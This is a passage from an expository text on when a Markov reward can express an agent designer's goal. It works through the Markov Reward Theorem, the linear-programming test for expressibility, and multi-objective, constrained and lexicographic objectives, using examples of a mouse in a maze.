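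Appetite causes a less obvious failure. Suppose a second cheese is worth only half as much as the first. A discount of 0.5 on eating gives two cheeses the right value, $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, but it also halves everything else that follows the first cheese, including the badness of a trap. If Alice thinks a trap is just as bad for a full mouse, eating has to halve the gap between cheese and nothing but leave the gap between nothing and the trap unchanged, and no single discount does both. She can avoid this problem if the mouse observes its own hunger, because eating when hungry and eating when full are then different transitions, each with its own reward.

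### The Markov Reward Theorem

The central result of Bowling and colleagues is that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$, a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, and a utility function $u$ representing the preference, with $u(\varepsilon) = 0$ and

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the discounted return written one step at a time, except that each transition may have its own discount.

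To prove this, we take the utility function $u$ given by the first four axioms and shift it so that the empty history $\varepsilon$ has utility 0. We define $r(t)$ as the utility of the history that consists of $t$ alone. If we substitute a history $h$ for $A$ and $\varepsilon$ for $B$ in the fifth axiom, take utilities, and multiply by $\gamma(t)+1$, we get the equation above, because the term with $u(\varepsilon)$ is 0. Conversely, the equation implies that $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A)$ and $u(t \cdot B) - \gamma(t)u(B)$ both equal $r(t)$. Setting them equal and rearranging gives the fifth axiom.

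This second half had a small gap when Bowling and colleagues published the paper at a 2023 conference. They stated the fifth axiom for gambles but checked it only for single histories. Their revised version closes the gap with a lemma showing that the equation for $u(t \cdot h)$ also holds when a gamble replaces $h$. It also links to a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and to a Python program that constructs the reward. The theorem is unchanged except for a clearer layout of its conditions.

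According to the theorem, the preference fixes the reward up to multiplication by a positive number, which is why doubling every reward in the maze was harmless and adding 1 to every reward was not. Potential-based shaping changes rewards by more than a multiple and still ranks policies the same way. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because shaping changes Alice's preference over unfinished histories. With shaping, entering the corridor earned 0.45, so a history that stops there is better than the empty history, whereas before they were equally good.

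The preference also fixes the discount, so Alice can't choose one later for convenience. If $\gamma(t)$ is the same number below 1 for every transition, she has an ordinary discounted goal. If it is always 1, she cares about total or average reward. If eating the cheese has a discount of 0, nothing after it matters, so the run has in effect ended.

Extending a preference over histories to policies relies on the "eventually always at least as good" rule, which Abel and Ho call natural but only one choice among several. The theorem also covers every conceivable gamble over histories, while any one maze produces only some of them. If a preference breaks an axiom only among histories that can't occur in the maze, there may still be a reward that ranks the maze's policies correctly. A goal that fails the test therefore has no reward that works in every environment, but it may still have one that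 works in Alice's.

### Constructing the reward

The proof also suggests how to find the reward by asking Alice questions. Bowling and colleagues give a procedure that sorts a set of short histories, finds the break-even gamble for each, and converts these gambles into rewards and discounts. Suppose the run ends at the cheese or the trap, and Alice ranks the cheese best and the trap worst. For each of the other histories, we ask her what chance of the cheese, with the trap otherwise, would be just as good.

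| History | Chance of cheese at break-even | Subtract 0.5 | Double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trap | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One step of walking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Crumb | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One step of walking, then cheese | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Cheese | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Subtracting 0.5 gives the empty history a utility of 0, and doubling merely makes the numbers tidier. The rewards for the single transitions are now in the last column: −1 for the trap, 0 for walking, 0.5 for the crumb and 1 for the cheese. We get the discount for walking by comparing the cheese with and without a walk before it:

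$$\gamma(\text{walk}) = \frac{u(\text{walk, cheese}) - u(\text{walk})}{u(\text{cheese})} = \frac{0.9 - 0}{1} = 0.9$$

The procedure in the paper instead compares each transition with the same transition done twice and sets $\gamma(t) = u(t \cdot t)/u(t) - 1$. This works for a transition with a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.9, because doing it twice is worth 3.8 and $3.8/2 - 1 = 0.9$. It fails for walking because it divides zero by zero. Using the cheese, or any other history whose utility isn't 0, as the second step avoids this problem.

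In the maze with 40 transitions, Alice has to judge only about 80 histories (each transition once and each transition twice), compared with some 550 billion pairs of policies. So few are enough if we assume that her preference satisfies the axioms, but we can't tell from her 80 answers whether it does so for longer histories.

### Discounts that vary, and discounts above 1

Researchers usually give every transition the same discount, which further restricts the possible goals. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates what this excludes with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. The agent can take a low, middle or high path, and can jump down a level but never climb back up. Staying on the low path has utility 100, staying on the middle one 0, and staying on the high one 50. Pitis also assigns utilities to some routes that jump down along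 the way. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the rewards that fit the low path and these routes imply that staying on the middle path is worth −20 and staying on the high path −30. Both values are wrong, and they rank the middle path above the high one. No other constant discount below 1 corrects this ranking.

This happens because a constant discount ties the value of staying forever to the value lost by staying one step longer. Suppose jumping at once is worth 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high path, and waiting one step first lowers either value by 10. With a constant discount of 0.9, the reward $r$ for waiting on the middle path must satisfy $r + 0.9 \times 80 = 70$, so $r$ is −2 and waiting forever is worth $-2/(1-0.9) = -20$. On the high path, $r + 0.9 \times 70 = 60$, so $r$ is −3 and waiting forever is worth −30. If the discount may vary, we can match all the original utilities. On the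 middle path, waiting gets a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, so waiting once is worth $0.875 \times 80 = 70$ and waiting forever is worth 0. On the high path, it gets a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, so waiting once is worth $25 + 0.5 \times 70 = 60$ and waiting forever is worth $25/(1-0.5) = 50$.

Pitis derives this form from seven axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, applied to pairs of a starting state and a policy. One of the others is that two policies are equally good if they differ only in situations that never arise. Another is that the agent's ranking of its plans for after an action doesn't change once it has taken the action. The last is that a switch to a different policy matters less and less the later it comes. The result is

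$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[U(s', \Pi)]$$

where $a\Pi$ means taking action $a$ and then following policy $\Pi$, and $s'$ is the next state. The factor $\Gamma$ is positive and can even exceed 1 at some steps, which makes everything afterwards matter more, as long as discounting prevails in the long run. Two economists, Meyer and Epstein, had argued for a cap of 1, on the grounds that repeating such a step would increase utility without limit. Pitis replies that this matters only if the agent can repeat the step. A chess program doesn't need to evaluate a game in which somebody plays the same opening move again and again.

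Pitis also proves that for any constant discount below 1, there is a reward that makes the right policy optimal and gives it the right value. But that reward can still rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, as happens in the cliff example. A learner that stops short of the optimum would then prefer a worse policy to a better one, like the mouse whose reward favoured the trap over waiting.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, consider two conditions on how preferences behave over time. A preference is memoryless if adding the same first step to two gambles never changes which is better:

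$$A \succsim B \iff t \cdot A \succsim t \cdot B$$

Together with the first four axioms, memorylessness gives each transition a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The goal of drinking before eating violates memorylessness because the drink reverses the ranking of cheese and nothing. Additivity is stronger because it requires that earlier history never change how strongly Alice prefers one continuation to another. This fixes the multiplier at 1 and leaves a plain sum of rewards. A mouse that values cheese less after a walk can satisfy memorylessness but not additivity.

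Bowling and colleagues prove that, given their other four axioms, their fifth, temporal γ-indifference, is equivalent to additivity when $\gamma = 1$. They also state that it is equivalent to memorylessness if $\gamma$ has no upper limit. The second equivalence needs a small correction because their proof assumes a positive discount, while the statement allows 0. If the run ends at the trap, then "trap, then cheese" and "trap, then nothing" are equally good, although cheese alone is better than nothing. Memorylessness rules out these preferences, but temporal γ-indifference allows them with a discount of 0, so the newer axiom is better suited to tasks that end.

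### Values that may not be comparable

If a Markov reward exists only when all five axioms hold, then anyone who writes one down has accepted all five for their goal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues question whether this is always appropriate, and their main concern is completeness. There may be no common scale for happiness and justice, or even for a walk on the beach and breakfast. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. They also cite Robert Aumann, who criticised completeness in 1962 for demanding so much of the person who holds the preference, and who developed a version of utility theory without it.

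How serious this is depends on what we require of a reward. If it may order unranked pairs either way, as with policy orderings, Alice doesn't need to rank exercise against meals, provided some complete ranking that satisfies the axioms agrees with everything she does rank. Bowling and colleagues require the reward to match her preferences exactly, which is impossible here because any two returns are either equal or one is larger. Giving unranked options equal returns doesn't help. If breakfast and the beach both earn 1 and a slightly better breakfast earns 1.01, Bob will always choose the better breakfast over the beach, although Alice never judged it better than the beach.

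The objection is therefore correct about what a reward can represent. It matters less for deciding what Bob should do, since he has to choose between breakfast and the beach, and Alice has no complaint about either. It matters more if she wants him to recognise that she hasn't decided, for example so that he asks her first, because her preference contains that information and the reward doesn't. Abel and colleagues conclude only that researchers should know what a reward leaves out and be open to other ways of describing goals, not that they should give up rewards.

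### People who break the axioms

Psychologists have found that people often violate the axioms. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did much of this work, and the economist Maurice Allais had earlier described choices that break independence in much the same way as Alice's preference for a guaranteed half-cheese. Bowling and colleagues give another example, which involves time. Somebody may prefer \$110 in 101 days to \$100 in 100 days but, once 100 days have passed, prefer \$100 immediately to \$110 the next day. If human goals don't fit the axioms, the theorem might seem not to apply to people.

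Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it, and that their theorem assumes only that people can express their goals rationally. Pitis similarly holds that we should expect agents with limited reasoning to violate the axioms, which describe how preferences ought to relate to one another, not how people actually choose.

The reply works well for mistakes. A mouse that turns left out of habit may still want the cheese on the right, and a person who misjudges the odds may still want the most money on average. It works less well for the person with the \$100. We could say that the patient plan was the real goal and taking the money early was a lapse, or that the impatient choice showed what the person really wanted. Either choice fits the axioms by itself, so we can't use the axioms to decide which one expresses the goal.

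The reply doesn't work for someone who understands the calculation and still thinks certainty is worth giving something up for. This person is pursuing a goal that itself violates independence, and calling the goal irrational only restates the axiom. A defender of the axiom could redescribe the outcomes so that "no cheese, after turning down a certain half" is worse than "no cheese, after a long shot". This restores independence, but if we can redescribe outcomes freely, we can make almost any choice satisfy the axiom, much as we could find a reward for any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour.

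The procedure for constructing a reward is also difficult in practice, because it starts from Alice's answers about gambles, and giving answers is behaviour too. If she answers as people usually do, some of her break-even points will contradict others, and somebody has to decide which to keep. Pitis concedes a version of this problem, noting that people have no obvious way to express preferences between whole policies from different starting points. Distinguishing goals from behaviour means the psychological evidence does not count against the theorem, but it gives Alice no way to find out her goal independently of her behaviour.

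## Checking whether a reward exists in a known environment

If Alice knows her maze completely, including its transition probabilities, start state and discount, she can calculate whether any Markov reward expresses her goal there, even if the goal breaks one of the five axioms. Abel and colleagues give a procedure that takes this description and a set of acceptable policies, and either returns a Markov reward that expresses the set or reports that none exists.

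### From acceptable policies to a reward

The procedure relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. The weights are the policy's expected discounted visits, which measure how often and how soon it takes each action in each state. If $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, then

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2\,p_2(s,a) + \dots, \qquad v_\pi(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

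The visits depend on the maze and the policy but not on the reward. Once we know them, we can write the requirement that one policy be worth more than another as a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can then find rewards that satisfy these inequalities, if any exist.

Take the mouse that passes through two rooms and in each either keeps to the wall or dashes across the floor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its four policies have these visits:

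| Policy | Wall, room 1 | Dash, room 1 | Wall, room 2 | Dash, room 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall, wall | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wall, dash | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Dash, wall | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Dash, dash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

If Alice accepts only the policy with no dashes, the procedure runs as follows.

1. List the fringe, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Here these are "wall, dash" and "dash, wall".
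2. Compute the visits of the acceptable policies and the fringe policies.
3. Write the constraints. All acceptable policies must have the same value, and they must beat every fringe policy by at least a margin $\epsilon$.
4. Find the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest $\epsilon$ is above 0, return those rewards. Otherwise return "none".

Write $w_1$ and $d_1$ for the rewards for the wall and the dash in room 1, and $w_2$ and $d_2$ for those in room 2. The constraints are then

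$$w_1 - d_1 \ge \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\,(w_2 - d_2) \ge \epsilon$$

We also have to limit the rewards, say to between −1 and 1, because doubling them all would double $\epsilon$. The largest possible $\epsilon$ is then 1.8, and a reward of 1 for each wall and −1 for each dash achieves it. The policy with no dashes has value 1.9, the policies with one dash have values 0.1 and −0.1, and the policy with two dashes has value −1.9.

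We placed no constraint on the policy with two dashes, yet its value came out below that of the acceptable policy. This always happens, because we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time without ever lowering its value. If we start from an acceptable policy, these changes can't take us out of the acceptable set, because the first policy outside it would be in the fringe, where values are lower. The set therefore contains an optimal policy. If we start from an unacceptable policy and change it step by step into that optimal policy, we must pass through the fringe. The starting policy's value is therefore no higher than that of some fringe policy, and so lower than that of every acceptable policy.

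Using the fringe greatly reduces the number of inequalities Alice needs. In the maze with ten squares and four actions, a single acceptable policy has $10 \times 3 = 30$ neighbours, so she needs 30 inequalities instead of about a million. Abel and colleagues say the fringe contains at most $|\mathcal{A}|$ policies for each acceptable one, which would be 4 here. The correct number is $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$, which is still small enough for their conclusions to hold.

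For the looser range version, we drop the requirement that acceptable policies have equal values, and we compare every acceptable policy with every fringe policy. Policy orderings and trajectory orderings also lead to linear programs, whose constraints come from the ranking.

### Running time

Abel and colleagues prove that the procedure runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. However, the input includes Alice's list of policies, which has a million entries if she ranks every policy in the ten-square maze. The result is most useful when the acceptable set is small or Alice ranks only a few policies.

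The rewards must also be free to take any value. If Alice restricts them to a few values, such as 0 and 1, the problem can become much harder. Abel and colleagues prove that one such variant, for policy orderings, is NP-hard. A fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, many of which have no known fast method.

The proof encodes a logic problem as rankings, with a reward of 1 standing for "true" and 0 for "false". If an action leads to one of two end states with even odds, and Alice ranks it above a guaranteed reward of 0 and below a guaranteed reward of 1, then exactly one of the two end states must have a reward of 1, like a statement and its negation. If another action leads to one of three end states and she ranks it above a guaranteed 0, at least one of the three must have a reward of 1. Choosing rewards that satisfy enough of these rankings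 means solving a logic problem known to be NP-hard. If fractions were allowed, a reward of 0.5 for both of the first two end states would satisfy the ranking, so the rankings would no longer encode the logic problem.

### A different action in each state

Now suppose Alice wants exactly one dash, in either room. Abstractly, the task is to take a different action in each of two states. Abel and colleagues use it to prove their main negative result, that for each of acceptable sets, policy orderings and trajectory orderings, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward exists.

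The acceptable policies are "wall, dash" and "dash, wall", and the fringe contains the other two. Whatever the rewards, the table of visits implies that

$$v(\text{wall, wall}) + v(\text{dash, dash}) = v(\text{wall, dash}) + v(\text{dash, wall})$$

because each side adds up to $w_1 + d_1 + 0.9\,w_2 + 0.9\,d_2$. If both acceptable policies are optimal, they share some value $V$, and the right side is $2V$. Neither unacceptable policy can be worth more than $V$, yet together they are worth $2V$, so each is worth exactly $V$. All four policies are then optimal, the largest possible $\epsilon$ is 0, and the procedure returns "none".

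Specific rewards give the same result. If the reward is 0.9 for a dash in the first room and 1 for a dash in the second, either dash alone is worth 0.9, but both together are worth 1.8. If we make both rewards negative, either dash alone is worth −0.9, and the mouse does best by never dashing. The range version doesn't help, because when two pairs of policies have the same average value, both policies in one pair can't beat both in the other.

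Whether an action is optimal in a state can't depend on what the agent did earlier. So if wall and dash are both optimal in each room, every combination of them is optimal too. The same problem affects more natural tasks, such as Abel and colleagues' example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. A Markov reward that makes both routes optimal also makes it optimal to step clockwise on one square and anticlockwise on the next, so the robot can shuttle between the two squares forever.

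*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a geometric version of the test, in which each policy's row of visits is a point in space. A Markov reward and a cutoff can separate the good policies from the bad ones if and only if no weighted average of the good points equals a weighted average of the bad points. With exactly one dash, the two good rows and the two bad rows have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.45, 0.45).

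Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to a violation of their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. The better action in the second room depends on what the mouse did in the first, so one of the first steps would need a negative discount, as with drinking before eating. Miura suggests that such sets violate independence instead. They do if we treat gambles with the same expected visits as identical, because an equal mixture of the good policies is then the same gamble as an equal mixture of the bad ones. If the gambles are over whole histories, as they are for Bowling and colleagues, the two mixtures differ and the goal can satisfy independence.

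The negative result doesn't hold in every finite environment. In an environment with a single state, a policy is a choice of action, so a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies. Abel and Ho therefore overstate the result when they informally describe it as covering every finite environment.

When the procedure returns "none", the problem may be how Alice has described the states. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest using the procedure to detect state descriptions that leave out information the task needs. Here the missing information is whether the mouse has already dashed, and adding it to the state makes the task expressible.

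### Preferences about unreachable states

Abel and colleagues also give a different kind of counterexample. In the original maze, suppose Alice accepts only the policy "turn left at the start, and go forward if in the corridor". A mouse that turns left stays in the dead end and never reaches the corridor, so it makes the same visits as a mouse that turns left but would wait in the corridor. Every reward therefore gives the two policies the same value, and none can express that Alice accepts the first and rejects the second.

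Bowling and colleagues reply that this goal requires a preference between identical outcomes. In their framework, policies are better or worse only because of the histories they produce, and these two policies produce the same histories. Miura excludes such cases by requiring that policies with the same visits be either both acceptable or both unacceptable.

The reply is convincing if Alice cares only about what happens. If she also cares about what the mouse would do in the corridor, perhaps because somebody could put it there one day, then she doesn't really believe that the corridor is unreachable, and she can include a small chance of starting there in her description of the maze. The two policies then have different visits, and a reward of 1 for turning left and 0.5 for going forward makes the accepted policy uniquely best. This change doesn't help with the goal of exactly one dash,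 which Abel and colleagues note remains inexpressible even if we compare values from every state.

### How often a reward exists

Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by running their procedure on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, with 200 sets for each data point. By default, an environment had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions, and each set contained two policies. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

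In nearly every condition, no reward could express some of the sets. More sets were expressible under the range version than under the stricter standard, and fewer were expressible as the sets grew larger. Expressibility fell most clearly as the acceptable policies became less alike. To control how much the policies differed, Abel and colleagues started from one policy and, in each state, replaced its action with a random one with a set probability.

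The argument about exactly one dash explains this trend. If two optimal policies differ in two or more states, we can copy one of the differing actions from the first policy to the second and get a third policy that is just as good. So if exactly two policies are optimal, they must differ in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, and only 8 of the other 80 differ from a given policy in one state, so most random pairs fail the stricter test.

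These small cases show that inexpressible sets also occur outside specially built examples. They can't show how many of people's actual goals are inexpressible, because people don't choose acceptable policies at random. They usually accept a set of policies for a shared reason, such as that all of them reach the cheese, and many such reasons are easy to reward. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they used.

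In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues tested whether a learner can use a reward that the procedure constructs. They used the four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, and made the agent slip sideways with probability 0.35. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent moved at right angles to the direction of progress and relied on slips to carry it forward. The learner used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. It trained for 250 episodes of ten steps each, and they averaged the results over 50 runs.

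With the constructed reward, Q-learning quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned behaviour close to those policies but not identical to either. Abel and colleagues scored the learner by its similarity to these cautious policies, which the usual reward was never meant to produce, so the result doesn't show that the usual reward is worse. The experiment does show that a real learner can learn the intended behaviour from the constructed reward. However, the designers had to know that behaviour in advance to construct the reward, and few designers would know it in a larger problem.

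### One reward for several environments

Alice may not know which maze Bob will face. If she can list the possible mazes, and they share the same states and actions, she can write the constraints for each one and solve them all together. Abel and colleagues show that this also takes polynomial time and finds a single reward that works in every maze whenever one exists. They also prove that there may be no such reward even if each maze has a suitable reward of its own.

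In a mouse version of their example, a kitchen and a cellar each have a red and a blue pedal, and the mouse starts in either room with equal probability. Alice wants it to press red in the kitchen and blue in the cellar. In the first maze, red keeps the mouse where it is and blue moves it to the other room, so the right policy takes it to the kitchen and keeps it there. A reward of 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the cellar expresses the task. In the second maze, the pedals have the opposite effects and the right policy keeps the mouse in the cellar, so the rewards have to be swapped, and no reward based on location works in both mazes.

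A reward for pressing the right pedal would work in both, but Abel and colleagues prove their theorem only for rewards that depend on the state alone. They suspect that it also holds for other Markov rewards, and a small variation on the two rooms shows that they are right about rewards for state–action pairs. Alice wants a single dash in room 1 to be exactly as good as a single dash in room 2, and both to be better than none. If the mouse always reaches room 2, the extra reward for dashing rather than keeping to the wall must be 0.9 times as large in room 1 as in room 2. If the door to room 2 opens only half the time, it must be 0.45 times as large. A reward can easily meet either condition, but it can meet both only if the extra reward is zero in both rooms, which makes a dash no better than keeping to the wall.

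Rewarding actions also has a drawback when environments differ. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which concerns inferring rewards from an expert's behaviour, uses rewards that depend only on states when several environments must share a reward, because the meaning of an action changes with its effects. If Alice chose the red pedal only because she wanted the mouse in the kitchen, rewarding the pedal in the second maze would send the mouse to the cellar. The conflict arose because she described her goal as a policy. A single reward for her actual goal, "be in the kitchen", works in both mazes.

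Other conflicts arise even when the goal is about outcomes. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give an example that we can adapt to a mouse that should reach the cheese without getting wet. One route always crosses a puddle. The other is a dry ledge, but with probability $p$ the mouse slips into a pond and stays there forever. The ledge is always better, because the puddle route never keeps the mouse dry. With a discount of 0.8, a reward of 1 for the cheese and a penalty of $r$ for each step in the water, the values are

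$$v(\text{puddle}) = 0.8 - r, \qquad v(\text{ledge}) = 0.8\,(1-p) - 5pr$$

The 5 appears because a penalty of $r$ at every step, discounted by 0.8, adds up to $5r$. If $p$ is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the ledge better. If $p$ is 0.3, the ledge has an expected penalty of $1.5r$ and the puddle a penalty of only $r$, so raising the penalty makes the ledge even worse by comparison. The ledge would be better only if $r$ were below −0.48, which would mean rewarding the mouse for getting wet.

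Littman and colleagues conclude that no reward gives the right incentives when $p$ is 0.3, but they assume that all water has the same penalty. A penalty of 1 for the puddle and 0 for the pond makes the ledge better for every $p$ below 1, and Abel and colleagues' procedure could find such a reward. However, a mouse trained with this reward would learn that ponds are harmless, and would have no reason to avoid one in a maze where it had the choice. A reward can therefore pass the test in a known environment by fitting that environment's peculiarities, without expressing what Alice cares about.

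Designers can also write a separate reward for each environment and look for a common one afterwards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) treat the separate rewards as evidence about one true reward and infer it from them. They found that this was faster and easier than designing a single reward for all the environments at once, and that it produced better solutions. The method works best when the separate problems are simpler than the joint one. It assumes that a true common reward exists, but the pedals example shows that there may not be one.

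Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know precisely which environment Bob will be in. This requirement is too strong for goals that satisfy the five axioms, because a reward built from preferences over histories works in any environment. It is a fair warning for goals that violate an axiom or that Alice has stated as policies. For these goals, she can test the mazes she considers likely, but a reward that works in all of them may still fail in one she didn't test.

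## Goals with several objectives, risk limits or targets

Many ordinary goals violate at least one of the five axioms. People want several things at once, worry about how badly a plan could go, or want a certain amount of something and no more. Skalse and Abate worked out when a Markov reward can rank all policies the same way as such a goal, and found that it usually can't.

### Combining several rewards into one

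Suppose the mouse needs both cheese and water, and each has its own reward. Turning left gets one unit of cheese and turning right gets one unit of water. Alice wants to maximise the smaller of the mouse's average amounts of cheese and water. Always turning left averages 1 unit of cheese and 0 of water, always turning right averages 0 of cheese and 1 of water, and tossing a coin averages 0.5 of each. The smaller averages are 0, 0 and 0.5, so Alice ranks the coin toss above both fixed policies. No single reward can produce this ranking, because it would make the value of the coin toss the average of the other two values, and an average can't exceed both.

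Skalse and Abate's theorem generalises this. Take any goal that ranks policies by their values under $k$ rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$, all with the same discount. If some Markov reward expresses the goal, then a weighted sum with fixed weights also expresses it:

$$R(s,a) = w_1 R_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k R_k(s,a)$$

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of its expected discounted visits. If two policies have the same value under each of the $k$ rewards, the goal treats them as equally good, so the single reward must give them equal values. A linear function of the visits that stays the same whenever $k$ other linear functions all stay the same must be a linear combination of those $k$ functions. The converse holds because a weighted sum of rewards is itself an ordinary reward, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*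 (2026) also notes.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people. If a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate in effect replace the members with rewards. Their version is harder to prove because it allows infinitely many outcomes and considers only the gambles that policies can produce in a given environment.

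The theorem implies that, for each of four common ways of combining rewards, a single reward is enough only if part of the objective makes no difference.

| Objective | Which policy is better | When one reward is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict priority (lexicographic) | The one with more of the first reward, with later rewards used only to break ties | All rewards that distinguish between policies rank them identically or in exact reverse |
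| Worst case | The one whose lowest value is higher | The same reward always has the lowest value |
| Thresholds | The one that meets more thresholds | Every threshold is met by all policies or by none |
| Constraint | The one with more of the first reward until it reaches a threshold, then the one with more of the second | All policies reach the threshold, none does, or both rewards rank policies identically |

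The worst-case row needs one more exception, which Skalse and Abate overlook. If the second reward is always twice the first, a policy's value is lower under the first reward when both values are positive, and lower under the second when both are negative. Neither reward always gives the lower value, but ranking policies by the lower value is the same as ranking them by the first reward.

Pitis and two co-authors showed in 2022 that even a plain sum of objectives can be inexpressible if their discounts differ. Suppose the mouse can choose at every step between cheese worth 1, discounted by 0.5 per step, and water worth 0.6, discounted by 0.9. The cheese is better at the first step, but five steps later it adds only $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$ to the total, while the water adds $0.6 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.35$. The best plan therefore switches to water, although nothing in the maze has changed.

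### Constraints on averages

Suppose Alice wants as much cheese as possible, as long as the water in the mouse's tank does not fall on average. Option A yields (1, 0), meaning one unit of cheese and no change in the water. Option B yields (5, −1), and option C yields (0, 1).

| Option | Average cheese | Average change in water | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 5 | −1 | No |
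| Even mix of A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Even mix of B and C | 2.5 | 0 | Yes |

Alice prefers A to B because B breaks the constraint. But she prefers an even mix of B and C to an even mix of A and C, since both are allowed and the first has more cheese. Mixing the same option into both reverses her preference, so the goal violates independence. It also violates continuity. She ranks the even mix of B and C above A, and A above B, but adding any further chance of B to the even mix breaks the constraint, so no combination of that mix and B is exactly as good to her as A. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained objectives can break both axioms.

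Designers often replace a constraint with a penalty. If Alice rewards cheese plus $\lambda$ times the change in water, A is worth 1, B is worth $5-\lambda$ and C is worth $\lambda$. Bob always chooses B if $\lambda$ is below 2.5 and always chooses C if it is above. At exactly 2.5, the even mix of B and C that Alice wants is worth 2.5, but so is choosing B every time, which breaks the constraint. So no value of $\lambda$ makes Bob prefer the mix to every alternative.

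If we keep the constraints instead, we can express a wide range of goals with them. Miura gives a policy several rewards and calls it acceptable if its value under each one reaches a lower bound. In the earlier example, a mouse should dash across exactly one of two rooms. Suppose each dash gives rewards of (1, −1) and each walk along the wall gives (0, 0), with a discount of 0.9. A policy with no dashes then has values (0, 0), a policy with one dash has (1, −1) or (0.9, −0.9), and a policy with two has (1.9, −1.9). Lower bounds of 0.5 and −1.5 accept exactly the two policies with one dash. No single Markov reward could separate those two from the others.

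Miura proves that this method can express any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided that policies with the same visits are either all in the set or all outside it. Each deterministic policy is a corner of the region formed by all possible visits, so a separate bound can cut off each bad corner. This may take as many rewards as there are bad policies. The guarantee doesn't extend to random policies. A mouse that tosses a coin in each room averages (0.95, −0.95) and meets both bounds, although it dashes twice a quarter of the time.

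### Strict priorities

The goal "avoid the cat at all costs, and then get as much cheese as possible" violates continuity but not independence. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that a preference like this still has a utility, but one that is a list of numbers. We compare two lists by their first numbers, and look at the second numbers only if the first are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extended this result to decisions made over time.

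They identify a simple condition under which two numbers are enough. The condition is that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble (one with no chance of it), and that preferences among safe gambles satisfy continuity. The bad outcome then has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has utility (0, $u$), where $u$ is an ordinary utility. A gamble's first number is minus the probability of the bad outcome.

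Suppose the dead end holds a crumb worth 0.5 and is safe, while the route to the cheese has a 1% chance of meeting the cat. The crumb's utility is (0, 0.5). The cheese's utility is (−0.01, 0.891), since the mouse gets a discounted 0.9 with probability 0.99. The mouse should take the crumb, even if the risk were only one in a billion. If the dead end also carried a 1% risk, the first numbers would tie and the mouse should go for the cheese.

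For memoryless preferences, Shakerinava and colleagues derive a reward with the same form as in the Markov Reward Theorem, $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \Gamma(t)\,u(h)$, where $r(t)$ is a list of numbers and $\Gamma(t)$ is a matrix that replaces the discount. They also prove that some fixed, deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. Constrained objectives lack this property, because the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. The proof requires a discount below 1 on every number in the list. In the cat example, the first number has no discount, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. Discounting that number would meet the requirement, but the mouse would then care less about meeting the cat later than about meeting it now.

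Strict priority is also very demanding. A learning agent only estimates risks, and two estimates are almost never equal, so it would hardly ever consider the second objective, the cheese. Some algorithms therefore allow a little slack in the first objective, which brings back a limited trade-off. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such objectives may be uncommon in practice.

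### Risk

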